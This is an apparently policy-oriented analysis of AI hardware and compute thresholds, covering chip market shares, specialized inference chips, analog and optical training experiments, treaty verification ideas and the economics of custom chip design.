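Nvidia's chips made up more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google's TPUs came second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Including its Nvidia chips, Google had 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which TPUs were a fifth.

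Amazon's Trainium2 adds about 5%, based on an estimated 1.4 million chips at 0.67 H100-equivalents each. AMD's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips make up most of the rest. Huawei sold about 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025, but its chips are much slower than Nvidia's and it makes far fewer of them, so its total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

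The custom share is probably rising. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, Google's main supplier, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. These chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

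Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from data sheets by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, counting integer and floating-point operations alike. Chips differ in memory, interconnects and software, so two chips with the same rating can do different amounts of useful work. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic speed.

The counts are also uncertain, especially for chips that a company makes for its own data centers. In January 2026, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips, and its central estimate was about 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it cut the estimate to 1.4 million in March after incorporating Amazon's disclosures. The difference of 1.1 million chips is equivalent in computing power to about 740,000 H100s, or 16 times the 45,000 that could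 complete a run of 10^26 operations in 87 days.

Amazon and the foundry that makes its chips both know how many it has, but outsiders lack access to their records. A government that wants to track custom chips should get its figures from foundries and chip owners, because public sales data will miss too much.

The best public count covers only the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and it omits startups' chips, which are the most specialized of all. The omitted chips probably add little capacity today, but they are the ones people worry could undermine compute thresholds.

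### Groq, Cerebras, Etched and Taalas

A GPU generating text for one user spends most of its time waiting for model weights to arrive from memory, and the makers of inference chips try to shorten that wait. The four best-known designs differ in how well they meet the additional requirements of training.

**Groq** keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory, which is much faster to read than separate memory chips. Such memory takes up a lot of space, and Groq's first-generation chip has only 230 megabytes of it. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 435 of these chips to run in 8 bits. Training it would take 1.6 terabytes of memory, or about 7,000 of these chips, compared with 20 H100s. The chip can do 16-bit arithmetic and overwrite its memory, so training is possible in principle. But Groq's software fixes the order of all operations in advance, so someone would have to write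 a new schedule for the backward pass and spread it over thousands of chips.

Nvidia, the largest GPU maker, now sells a specialized inference chip alongside its GPUs. It agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and in March 2026 it presented a chip based on that technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

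**Cerebras** makes chips that can be used for training, each from an entire silicon wafer. The latest version has 44 gigabytes of memory. The full model stays in a separate memory system, which sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time. During training, the wafer sends back the gradients and the memory system updates the weights, so the 1.6 terabytes don't have to fit on the wafer. In 2023 Cerebras released a family of language models trained this way. The largest had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations, a five-hundredth of the European threshold. OpenAI now uses Cerebras machines for inference, as Peake notes.

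A Cerebras wafer has about 57 times the area of an H100 chip. A cluster rule that counted chips would count the wafer as one chip, while a rule based on speed would measure its actual performance.

**Etched** announced a chip called Sohu in 2024 that runs only transformers. It has high-bandwidth memory, so memory capacity is less of a problem than for Groq, but its fixed design could prevent training. Etched saves circuitry by building a transformer's steps into the hardware, and the backward pass requires other steps. The chip would have to multiply by transposed weight matrices, store the activations, calculate how errors flow back through the attention layers and then update the weights. If its circuits can't do this, another processor has to handle the backward pass, which accounts for two-thirds of all training operations. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*,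 Sohu and Groq's chips would probably be inefficient at pretraining, if they work for it at all.

**Taalas**, a Toronto startup founded in 2023, has taken specialization furthest. Its first chip, the HC1, has the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its transistors. A second chip is meant for models of about 20 billion parameters. On August 6, 2026, AMD agreed to buy the company for an undisclosed price.

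Because its weights are fixed, the HC1 can't train even the model it contains, and a new model requires a new chip. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change, and that Taalas needs about two months to prepare each new design for production. A large training run changes the weights about a million times, so at two months per change, the run would take over 160,000 years.

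The HC1 produces close to 17,000 tokens per second, which Taalas says is 73 times the rate of Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power. As with IBM's NorthPole, much of the lead depends on how busy the GPU is. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, the HC1 performs about 270 trillion operations per second. The H200's implied rate of 233 tokens per second takes less than 4 trillion, although its peak is about 990 trillion in 16 bits, so it was evidently serving a single user or very few. At 30% of its peak, the H200 would generate about 18,600 tokens per second in total, spread over many users. The HC1 would still have the advantages of lower power draw and faster answers for each user.

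Taalas and Groq keep the weights on the chip, which avoids one bottleneck that matters for regulation, the high-bandwidth memory that most AI chips need. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) makes this point about the AMD deal. A government that tracked AI chips through purchases of this memory would miss both designs.

### How inference chips can contribute to training

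Besides generating synthetic data, an inference chip can help with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model generates many answers to a problem, which is inference. A program or another model then scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The share of operations that goes into generating text depends on how much of it the developer throws away. If the developer trains a model of the same size on one token out of every *k* generated, the usual factors of 2 for inference and 6 for training mean that generation accounts for

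2*k* / (2*k* + 6) = *k* / (*k* + 3)

of the operations. That is 25% if the developer keeps everything and 77% if it keeps one token in ten. The formula leaves out scoring the answers, which adds more inference.

Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations because GPUs spend much of generation waiting for data from memory. Suppose a developer trains on every token it generates, and its GPUs reach 30% of their peak speed in training but only 5% in generation. Generation then takes 2/0.05 = 40 units of time for every 6/0.3 = 20 units of training, or two-thirds of the total. An inference chip ten times as cost-effective at generation would cut the cost of generation by 90%, making the whole reinforcement-learning phase 2.5 times cheaper.

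The rest of the training run limits the gain. If the developer spends as much on ordinary pretraining as on reinforcement learning, the total falls from 120 units to 84, or by a factor of 1.4. Even a chip that generated text for free would reduce the total only by a factor of 1.5. An inference chip could undermine a threshold this way only if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and most of its cost came from generation.

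Estimates of companies' chip use show how much inference they already do, but the estimates don't separate out the text generated for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024 a larger share went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than final training runs.

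The even split suggests a simpler way for inference chips to help with training. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it moved all its users to specialized inference chips, it could free about 870,000 H100-equivalents for training without buying more GPUs. The extra training would still count toward any compute threshold, but a regulator who tracked only training-capable chips would see no change in their number.

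Inference capacity is also growing faster than total operations per second, the usual measure of chip speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over one year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A cluster limit in operations per second will therefore become a worse guide to how much text a cluster can generate, and so to how much it can contribute to reinforcement learning.

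Some inference chips can generate synthetic data but can't be used for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model changes as it learns, so the developer has to keep sending new weights to the chips that generate the answers. Groq's chips can load new weights. The HC1 can't, so it could only generate synthetic data, and only with the 8-billion-parameter model built into it, which is far from the best available.

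Moving generation to other hardware doesn't change whether the law counts it, but makes it harder to detect, because an inspector who saw a building full of inference chips might reasonably assume they were serving customers.

### Chips that can only run models

The same specialization could help enforce a ban on large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), proposes chips that run models efficiently but are too inefficient at training to be practical for it. If a country filled a data center with such chips, inspectors could rule out a large training run there without examining the computations. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea's feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to four years.

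Existing inference chips would not be enough to prevent training, so the proposed chips would have to be designed to prevent it. According to Scher and Thiergart, people could probably repurpose many existing inference chips for training without much effort, and they cite a blog post in which someone did this with Amazon's Inferentia. Some chips may be impossible to repurpose because they can perform operations only in a fixed order, but a state trying to break a treaty would put in far more effort than the blogger did. MIRI similarly warns that a determined state might be able to train on Sohu and Groq's chips, even if they are bad at it.

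Blocking training on ordinary GPUs would be even harder. An agreement could in theory ban the software operations of the backward pass, but these are mostly matrix multiplications, which the forward pass also uses. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as having low feasibility, estimate that it would take 2 to 15 years to develop, and add that it may be impossible.

Limiting the links between chips looks easier. Inspectors could let a country connect 128 chips to each other at full speed but tightly limit the data going in and out of the group. If the group generates a million tokens per second, at 4 bytes each, sending them out takes 4 megabytes per second. To help other groups train a model with 100 billion parameters, it would have to send about 200 gigabytes of gradients after each step, which takes 14 hours at that rate. An ordinary run needs a step every few seconds. Some distributed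 training methods exchange updates only once every 500 steps or so, which would cut the delay to an average of 100 seconds per step. That is still too slow, but better compression could narrow the gap, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may defeat the limit.

Taalas has come close to building what MIRI wants, although for commercial reasons. A chip with fixed weights can't train its own model, whatever software its owner writes, and a data center that uses only such chips can run only the models built into them. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips contain no hidden programmable circuits, for example by checking the design and testing randomly chosen chips. Owners would also have to replace their chips whenever they wanted a new model. Many companies would refuse to do that today, but it would matter much less under a treaty that halted the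 development of new models.

Even chips like these could generate training data for a run elsewhere, since a network link too slow for gradients can easily carry tokens. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and accept that future agreements may also have to cover inference and training after pretraining. A treaty that exempted inference-only chips from monitoring would at least need to keep limits on how much of their output a developer may train on.

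## Laboratory results on analog, optical and brain-inspired hardware

The laws' definitions of an operation fit digital chips better than they fit machines that compute with electric currents, light or spikes. But no published experiment has come close to training a leading model on such a machine. In one of the largest experiments, an optical processor helped train a language model with 1.07 billion parameters. The run took ten times as long as ordinary training on a GPU, and the optics did a few percent of the arithmetic.

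### Multiplying with stored resistances

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which is the inverse of its resistance. Applying a voltage to the cell multiplies that voltage by the weight because, by Ohm's law, the current equals the voltage times the conductance. If two cells on the same wire have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the currents through them are the products, 1 and 6 microamps, and the wire carries their sum, 7 microamps. A grid of 128 by 128 cells does 16,384 multiplications at once this way, without fetching weights from a separate memory.

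The inputs and outputs usually stay digital, so converters have to turn each number into a voltage and each current back into a number. These converters can use up much of the energy that analog computing saves. In *Perovskite Neuromorphic Engine for Transformer Architectures*, one transformer block took 5.37 millijoules on a GPU, 0.32 on an accelerator that did only the multiplications in analog, and 0.09 on hardware that did every step in analog. Avoiding the conversions saved almost three-quarters of the energy that the partly analog version used.

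The physical chips run small networks. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* presents an IBM chip from 2023. Five of these chips ran a speech model with 45 million weights, using more than 140 million cells of a phase-change material, whose resistance depends on how much of it is crystalline. The best of the five performed 12.4 trillion operations per joule, according to *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*. An H100 card performs about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at its rated speed and power. However, the IBM chip lacks the digital cores and working memory that a product would need. Nvidia's 4-bit digital test chip, made with a newer manufacturing process, reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule.

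Another research chip, NeuRRAM, can train networks as well as run them. It used 2.3 times less energy than its digital counterparts, according to *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*, but it has only about 3 million cells.

The results for language models all concern inference (running a trained model) and rely heavily on simulated noise. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, retrained models of up to 3.8 billion parameters to tolerate analog errors, and the models then performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. Tan and Isoaho (2026), in *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference*, simulated a machine that switches between analog and digital arithmetic as it runs. This reduced the estimated use of computing resources by 45%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts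 text, rose by about 8%.

Storage density is improving. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes an analog design based on flash memory that fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimeter. At that density, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 21,000 square millimeters of silicon, roughly the area of 26 H100 chips, which is large but no longer absurd.

### Computing with light

Optical processors multiply by sending light through something that weakens or scatters it by a set amount. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built mainly at Microsoft. Sixteen tiny lamps shine through a panel whose pixels represent the weights, and 16 detectors add up the light that arrives. Analog circuits process the result and send it back to the lamps. This loop repeats every 20 nanoseconds until the signal settles.

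The machine holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it works through 16 sets in turn. It recognized handwritten digits and items of clothing, but an ordinary digital layer first compressed each image from 784 numbers to 16. That layer has 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the 256-weight optical part. The signal settles on an answer in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled it for 6,400 nanoseconds to average out noise.

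Companies such as Lightmatter and Lightelligence use light only for the multiplications and electronics for the rest. Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, warn that repeatedly converting between light and electricity can cancel the gain. Many optical chips also draw power even when idle, to keep their components tuned.

Noise limits the size of optical chips too. *Neuromorphic photonic computing with an electro-optic analog memory* reports a calculated limit for one design of a grid with 60 rows of 108 weights at 5-bit precision. Storing 100 billion weights would take more than 15 million grids of that size.

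### Spikes, random bits and qubits

Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron adds up the short pulses it receives and sends out a pulse when the total passes a limit. A neuron that receives no pulses does almost no work, so the chip saves energy when most neurons are inactive. Kashif and colleagues report that Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs at similar accuracy. This saving may not carry over to language models, which are much larger than digit recognizers and usually have most of their neurons active.

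IBM's NorthPole, the main example in that paper, is a digital chip that does not send spikes. It multiplied 4-bit numbers in the test, so its operations are easy to count. Its 28,356 tokens per second on a 3-billion-parameter model come to about 170 trillion operations per second, or 0.25 trillion per joule. That is less than a tenth of the H100's rated 8-bit figure. The GPU looked so much worse in the comparison because it was nearly idle.

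Probabilistic chips use randomness as part of the calculation. The Z1, from the American startup Extropic, consists of bits that flip at random, and each bit's chance of being 0 or 1 depends on up to 16 others. Averaging many flips gives an ordinary number. Extropic's *Z1T* (September 2026) describes transformer-like models for the chip. Each output in these models depends on only four inputs, compared with thousands in a normal transformer. A conventional reconfigurable chip handles the steps that the Z1 can't perform.

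By Extropic's own estimate, the energy saving over an H100 is more than 100-fold, but this covers only generating text. A buyer would need to know the energy used for text of equal quality. Extropic also found that the error of its sparse models falls predictably as they grow, much as it does for ordinary transformers. This matters more for the long term because it suggests that such models might improve with scale.

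Quantum computers are poorly suited to training AI models, which requires processing an enormous amount of ordinary data. A quantum computer can work on many combinations of values at once, but a measurement returns only one of them. The known large speedups are for problems with a small input and a special structure, such as factoring a number, and don't apply to loading trillions of tokens. The standard way to calculate a gradient on a quantum circuit also requires running the circuit many times at each of at least two settings for every parameter. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) mentions a D-Wave machine that learned to recognize digits as accurately as software, but it relied on outside memory to store its intermediate states.

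### The devices compared

*Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) describes the second device in the table, a phase-change chip for modeling the surface of the brain. The LightOn processor helped train the language model.

| Device | Task | Largest model | Training or inference | Energy claim | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change chip | Speech recognition | 45 million weights | Inference | 12.4 trillion operations per joule | Digital cores and working memory |
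| 40-nanometer phase-change chip | Brain-surface modeling | Grids of 128 × 128 weights | Inference | 12 to 25 times less power than earlier special-purpose chips | The surrounding system, which the team simulated |
| Microsoft optical computer | Images of digits and clothing | 4,096 weights | Inference | 500 trillion operations per joule | It is a projection; digital layers do part of the work |
| LightOn optical processor | Film dialogue | 1.07 billion parameters | Training, with a GPU | About 50 trillion operations per joule at peak | The computer beside it |
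| Intel Loihi 2 | Images of digits | Small classifier | Inference | 0.0025 mJ per image | Kashif and colleagues give no breakdown |
| IBM NorthPole | Text generation | 3 billion parameters | Inference | 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 | The host server; the H100 was mostly idle |
| Extropic Z1 | Text generation | Sparse Z1T models | Inference | Over 100 times better than an H100 | It is an estimate, not a measurement |

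### Why training is harder than inference

Analog arithmetic is never exact. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) measures how errors in the weights affect an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 78.9% without noise, 75.3% with 4% noise and 67.7% with 6.7% noise. A drop of a few points may be acceptable in a finished model, but in training, errors also enter the backward pass and the weight updates, where they can easily be larger than the gradients.

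The noise is also hard to model. Simulations often assume that errors follow a bell curve, but *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) fits its noise model to measurements from hundreds of chips. Phase-change cells add drift, a slow change in resistance after each write. A three-month run would have to correct for this drift repeatedly.

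Limited precision also prevents analog cells from replacing most of the memory used in training. The cells in Maier's example can hold 16 levels, or 4 bits. As with BitNet, that is too coarse to record a single training step, so the developer also needs the optimizer's running averages and a precise digital copy of every weight. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an analog array could replace the 16-bit weights, but about 1.4 of the 1.6 terabytes of training memory would still be needed.

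Rewriting also wears out memory cells. Flash memory typically survives 1,000 to 100,000 rewrites, while a large training run has more than a million steps. Phase-change cells last longer, though Zhou and Dong still list endurance as an obstacle for optical chips that use them. Even inference can require constant rewriting. As *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains, a chip can write an ordinary layer's weights once and keep them, but attention multiplies by values that change with the text. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using easily rewritten cells that store electric charge.

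A developer could reduce the wear by collecting small updates in the digital copy and writing them to the cells only once they add up. If each cell changed every 100 steps, a run of 1.25 million steps would need 12,500 rewrites per cell, which good flash could survive. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) covers only adapting an existing language model to analog hardware without retraining all of it, which doesn't help anyone train a new model.

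The hardest obstacle is backpropagation, the standard way of doing the backward pass. It sends the model's error back through the same weights, so a physical device has to run in reverse with matching weights. Backpropagation also requires the exact slope of every nonlinear step. A grid of resistances can run in reverse because current flows both ways, but the nonlinear steps usually still need a digital processor.

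### Ways around backpropagation

The most common solution is to train a digital model of the device and copy the weights over, as Kalinin and colleagues did. This poses no problem for a compute threshold, since the whole training run takes place on ordinary chips. It doesn't reduce training compute and often increases it, because simulating a physical device accurately takes extra computation.

A second method, physics-aware training, runs the forward pass on the device and the backward pass on a digital model. It has trained optical, mechanical and electronic systems, and Momeni and colleagues cite an optical one with 10,000 parameters. But the backward pass accounts for two-thirds of the operations in ordinary training, so even if the device did the forward pass instantly, training would be at most 1.5 times faster.

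Developers can also treat the device as a black box, change a weight slightly and see whether the error falls. In the simplest version, this takes one trial per weight. With 100 billion weights and the 180 nanoseconds that Microsoft's machine needs to settle, computing the gradient for one example would take five hours, and 1.25 million steps would take about 700 years. Changing all the weights at once is faster but gives a much noisier estimate.

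Other methods give each layer its own training objective, so no error has to travel backward. In *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained networks using only forward passes, but their optical example was a simulation. In equilibrium propagation, the device settles into a low-energy state twice under slightly different conditions, and the difference between the two states shows how to adjust each weight. Momeni and colleagues report that methods of this kind could use 10,000 times less energy than GPU training. The hardware demonstrations are small, and Momeni and colleagues conclude that no method has yet matched backpropagation in scale and performance.

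Feedback alignment has advanced furthest. It sends the error directly to each layer through a fixed grid of random numbers, instead of passing it backward through the weights. The network gradually adjusts until this crude signal becomes useful. Nobody needs to control or even know the random numbers, so a light-scattering material can supply them.

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used this method to train the model with 1.07 billion parameters. A panel of tiny mirrors wrote the error onto a laser beam, the beam passed through the scattering material, and a camera recorded the result. Everything else ran on a GPU. The optical system drifted by about 3% in 20 hours. In simulations on a small network, far larger drift did no harm, although trained weights would be more sensitive to drift.

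The model learned to write dialogue with character names in the right places, though its lines often had little to do with each other. The team had cut its context to 24 tokens to keep the run short. Optical training did better on wide networks. On a network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, about 2% less than the 13.39 milliseconds for backpropagation. However, a GPU running feedback alignment by itself was 1.9 times as fast as the optical version at the largest size that fit in the GPU's memory. The case for optics therefore depends on networks wider than any the team could compare directly.

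### Three ways to count an optical training run

The LightOn processor multiplied a list of 1,016 numbers by a 1,016-by-2,040 grid of numbers with each laser flash. A digital chip needs about 4.1 million operations to do the same calculation. The processor did it in one physical step, which might count under a law as 4.1 million operations, one operation or none.

Counting the equivalent digital operations works well here. At 1,460 flashes per second, the optics did the equivalent of 6 billion operations per second, or about 4 × 10^14 in 20 hours. By the usual formula, training this model on two passes through its 1.2 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^16 operations. Leaving the optics out of the legal count would therefore lower the total by only about 3%.

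The method gives a misleading result if a regulator uses the device's rated speed. At full resolution, each flash counts as 4.6 trillion operations (the paper's supplement gives 4.6 billion, apparently a slip). At 340 flashes per second, the rated speed is about 1,500 trillion operations per second, or about three-quarters of an H100's 8-bit speed. But in the language task the device ran at 1/250,000 of its rated speed, and it can multiply only by fixed random numbers. A rule for single chips would need to cover what a device can multiply by, as well as how fast.

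Energy is a worse measure. The optical processor drew 27 watts, while the computer beside it drew 474 when working and 77 when waiting. The run used roughly 3 to 10 kilowatt-hours, depending on how much of the 20 hours the computer spent waiting. Two hours of backpropagation on the same computer would use about 1 kilowatt-hour. Under an energy threshold, the optical run would have counted as several times larger, although it produced a similar model that had learned somewhat less. For a wide network of 100 layers, optical training used less energy than backpropagation, at 19.6 joules per example compared with 26.1. If a device cut energy use a hundredfold, its owner could do a hundred times as much training under the same energy threshold.

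The third way is to count from the model's size and the amount of data. This gives 1.5 × 10^16 for the run on any hardware, and an official can check it without knowing anything about optics. The method requires deciding what counts as a parameter. The scattering material at full resolution acts as a grid of more than 2 trillion numbers, but nobody trains them, so they should not count. The formula must also include repeated passes. Microsoft's machine passes its signal through the same weights about nine times per input, so a formula that assumes one pass would count about a ninth of the work.

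The best rule combines the first and third methods. Officials would count the operations that a digital machine needs for the same training run, including repeated passes, which matches the better reading of "equivalent" in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. This count might slightly overstate the capability of a model trained by a weaker method such as feedback alignment.

### Whether neuromorphic chips need their own rules now

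Kashif and colleagues argue that regulators should not wait, for reasons that go beyond compute thresholds. A neuromorphic chip can keep learning after its owner installs it, so its weights may no longer match the ones an auditor examined. It may also learn from whatever its sensors pick up, which makes the training data hard to document. They expect such chips to be used in medical devices and vehicles, where they may not be closely monitored. Ansari repeats their view that the problem is already urgent.

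One newly proposed measurement is the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard test. This would be useful public information, but it can't replace a compute threshold because it measures the hardware's efficiency, not the amount of training. Another is the share of a chip's weights that changed over a given period. It deserves more attention because it could reveal training on hardware that its owner had declared to be for inference only. Inspectors would have to trust or test the circuit that reports the changes.

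The opposing view is that a mature alternative to GPUs would take years to develop and governments would have warning. Ansari quotes a hardware engineer as saying that new chips take years to design and manufacture and even longer to displace older ones, and says monitoring the construction of chip factories is already feasible. Kashif and colleagues themselves describe neuromorphic production runs as small and the supply chain as "still juvenile". The European threshold is about 650 million times the 1.5 × 10^16 operations used in the optical run. If the compute used in optical runs grew fourfold a year, as it has for leading models, it would reach the threshold in about 15 years, although a rich company with a working design could move much faster.

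For training thresholds, the evidence favors waiting, provided someone monitors how the hardware develops. The urgent problems that Kashif and colleagues describe concern small devices that continue learning while in use, and rules for medical devices and vehicles can address these problems.

Watching chip factories alone would not be enough, however. Microsoft's machine uses consumer-grade parts, and the LightOn processor combines a commercial laser, an off-the-shelf mirror panel and an industrial camera, so a buyer of such parts would hardly stand out. A better warning sign would be a published or leaked result showing that a non-digital device did most of the arithmetic in training a billion-parameter model and finished sooner than a GPU. Regulators could decide now that such a result would trigger a review of their definitions.

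## What a custom chip costs and who could afford one

An advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars to design, so a custom design pays for itself only if its owner needs tens of thousands of chips. That excludes small groups and leaves mostly large companies that regulators already know about. This calculation doesn't apply to states that can't buy GPUs, because they have no cheaper alternative. AI design tools may cut the cost considerably in the next few years, though the most dramatic claims about them concern chips that nobody has manufactured.

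### Estimates of design cost

Before making any chips, a company has to pay for engineers, licensed circuit blocks, verification (checking that the design works), software and masks. Published estimates of the total rise steeply with each manufacturing generation. The think tank ITIF (2023) cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey of $175 million at 10 nanometers and $540 million at 5. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) used much lower figures. NDTV's *Anthropic Exploring Possibility Of Designing Its Own AI chips* cites industry sources for a figure of about half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip. The highest estimate, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), is $725 million for a 2-nanometer chip, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now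 Costs $725 Million to Design*).

| Chip | Estimated design cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized chip, older process, 2018 | $30 million | Thompson and Spanuth |
| Specialized chip, newest process, 2018 | $80 million | Thompson and Spanuth |
| 10 nm | $175 million | ITIF |
| 5 nm | $540 million | ITIF |
| Advanced AI chip, 2026 | about $500 million | NDTV |
| Large 2 nm chip | $725 million | Shilov |

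The estimates differ partly because they count different things. According to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, the IBS figure assumes a company that owns no earlier designs and develops everything itself, a limitation IBS acknowledges. Shilov points out that startups license whatever they can and usually design much smaller chips. Without software, the IBS estimate falls to $411 million. But Nvidia and other large companies spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on a family of chips. The cost of a serious AI training chip could probably be anywhere between $100 million and $1 billion, and the calculations below use $500 million.

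Masks are the hardest cost to avoid because every new design needs its own set. SemiAnalysis estimates that a set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes from 90 to 45 nanometers, over $1 million at 28 nanometers, over $10 million at 7 and around $40 million at 3. A company that finds a serious error in its first chips has to pay for at least some of the masks again.

The silicon itself is cheap by comparison. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2020 that a 5-nanometer wafer cost about $17,000, or $238 for each chip of roughly 600 square millimeters. A 2-nanometer wafer reportedly costs $30,000 (TrendForce, *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit*, 2025). At that price, the silicon for a chip of the same size would cost about $420. Memory, packaging and suppliers' profits make up most of the several thousand dollars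 that Google and Amazon pay for computing capacity equal to one H100.

### The original argument for specialization

Khan and Mann's CSET report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) made the economic case for custom chips before compute thresholds existed. The report argues that general-purpose chips used to be more economical because their makers could spread design costs over huge sales and because shrinking transistors made each new generation much better. Specialized chips became economical as that progress slowed and demand for AI grew. Khan and Mann calculate that an AI chip 1,000 times as efficient as a CPU gives the same gain as 26 years of CPU improvement.

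The same reasoning favors a custom chip much less when the alternative is a GPU. Computing per dollar from AI GPUs has doubled about every 2.1 years, so the twofold advantage that seems plausible for a custom training chip equals about two years of GPU progress, which is roughly how long the chip takes to design.

Thompson and Spanuth turned the argument into a formula. A specialized chip costs more than a CPU, because fewer buyers share the design cost. For the same money, a buyer could get a CPU now and replace it with better ones over the next *T* years. If CPUs improve at a continuous rate *r*, the specialized chip does the same total work when its initial speed-up equals

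(e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

Their example assumes $30 million in design costs, $50 to produce each chip, and CPUs that cost $100 and last four years. If 81,000 buyers share the design cost, each specialized chip costs about $420, enough to buy CPUs for almost 17 years. If CPUs get 8% faster each year, their average speed over that period is about twice the initial speed, so a specialized chip has to be about twice as fast as the first CPU to break even.

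| Speed-up over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

CPUs improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, which is why Thompson and Spanuth expected many more users to switch to specialized chips. But AI GPUs are improving about as fast as CPUs did in the early 2000s. A doubling every 2.1 years is 39% a year. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100, from 2016, which implies 60% a year. GPUs therefore haven't had the slowdown that favored custom chips over CPUs.

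The numbers in the table don't apply directly to AI training. Replacing a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars can save far more than replacing a $100 CPU, so a buyer needs fewer chips to justify a custom design. The formula also assumes that the buyer uses one processor at a time and spends any spare money on later replacements. An AI company can instead buy more GPUs immediately and run them side by side.

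### The break-even number

For someone who buys chips in bulk, a simpler formula works better:

break-even number of chips = design cost / saving per chip

If the design costs $500 million and each custom chip saves $20,000, the owner needs 25,000 chips to recover the design cost. Google's TPU v6e costs $4,400 per H100-equivalent and Amazon's Trainium2 costs $5,900, while an H100 costs about $25,000. These prices suggest a saving of about $20,000 per chip. But the two custom chips came out two years later than the H100, and by then the same GPU capacity cost only around $15,000. The saving over a GPU of the same age is closer to $10,000, so the owner needs 50,000 chips.

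Lower power use adds little to this. An H100 uses 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the power used by the data center's equipment. A chip that used half as much would save about $1,800 in electricity over four years, assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The table gives the break-even number in H100-equivalents for a design cost of $500 million. The last column shows how many operations that number of H100s would perform in 90 days at 40% of peak speed.

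| Assumption | Saving per chip | Break-even number | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the custom chip costs nothing | $25,000 | 20,000 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Compared with a 2022 GPU | $20,000 | 25,000 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Compared with a GPU of the same age | $10,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Same, with a 50% chance that the chip fails | $5,000 on average | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |

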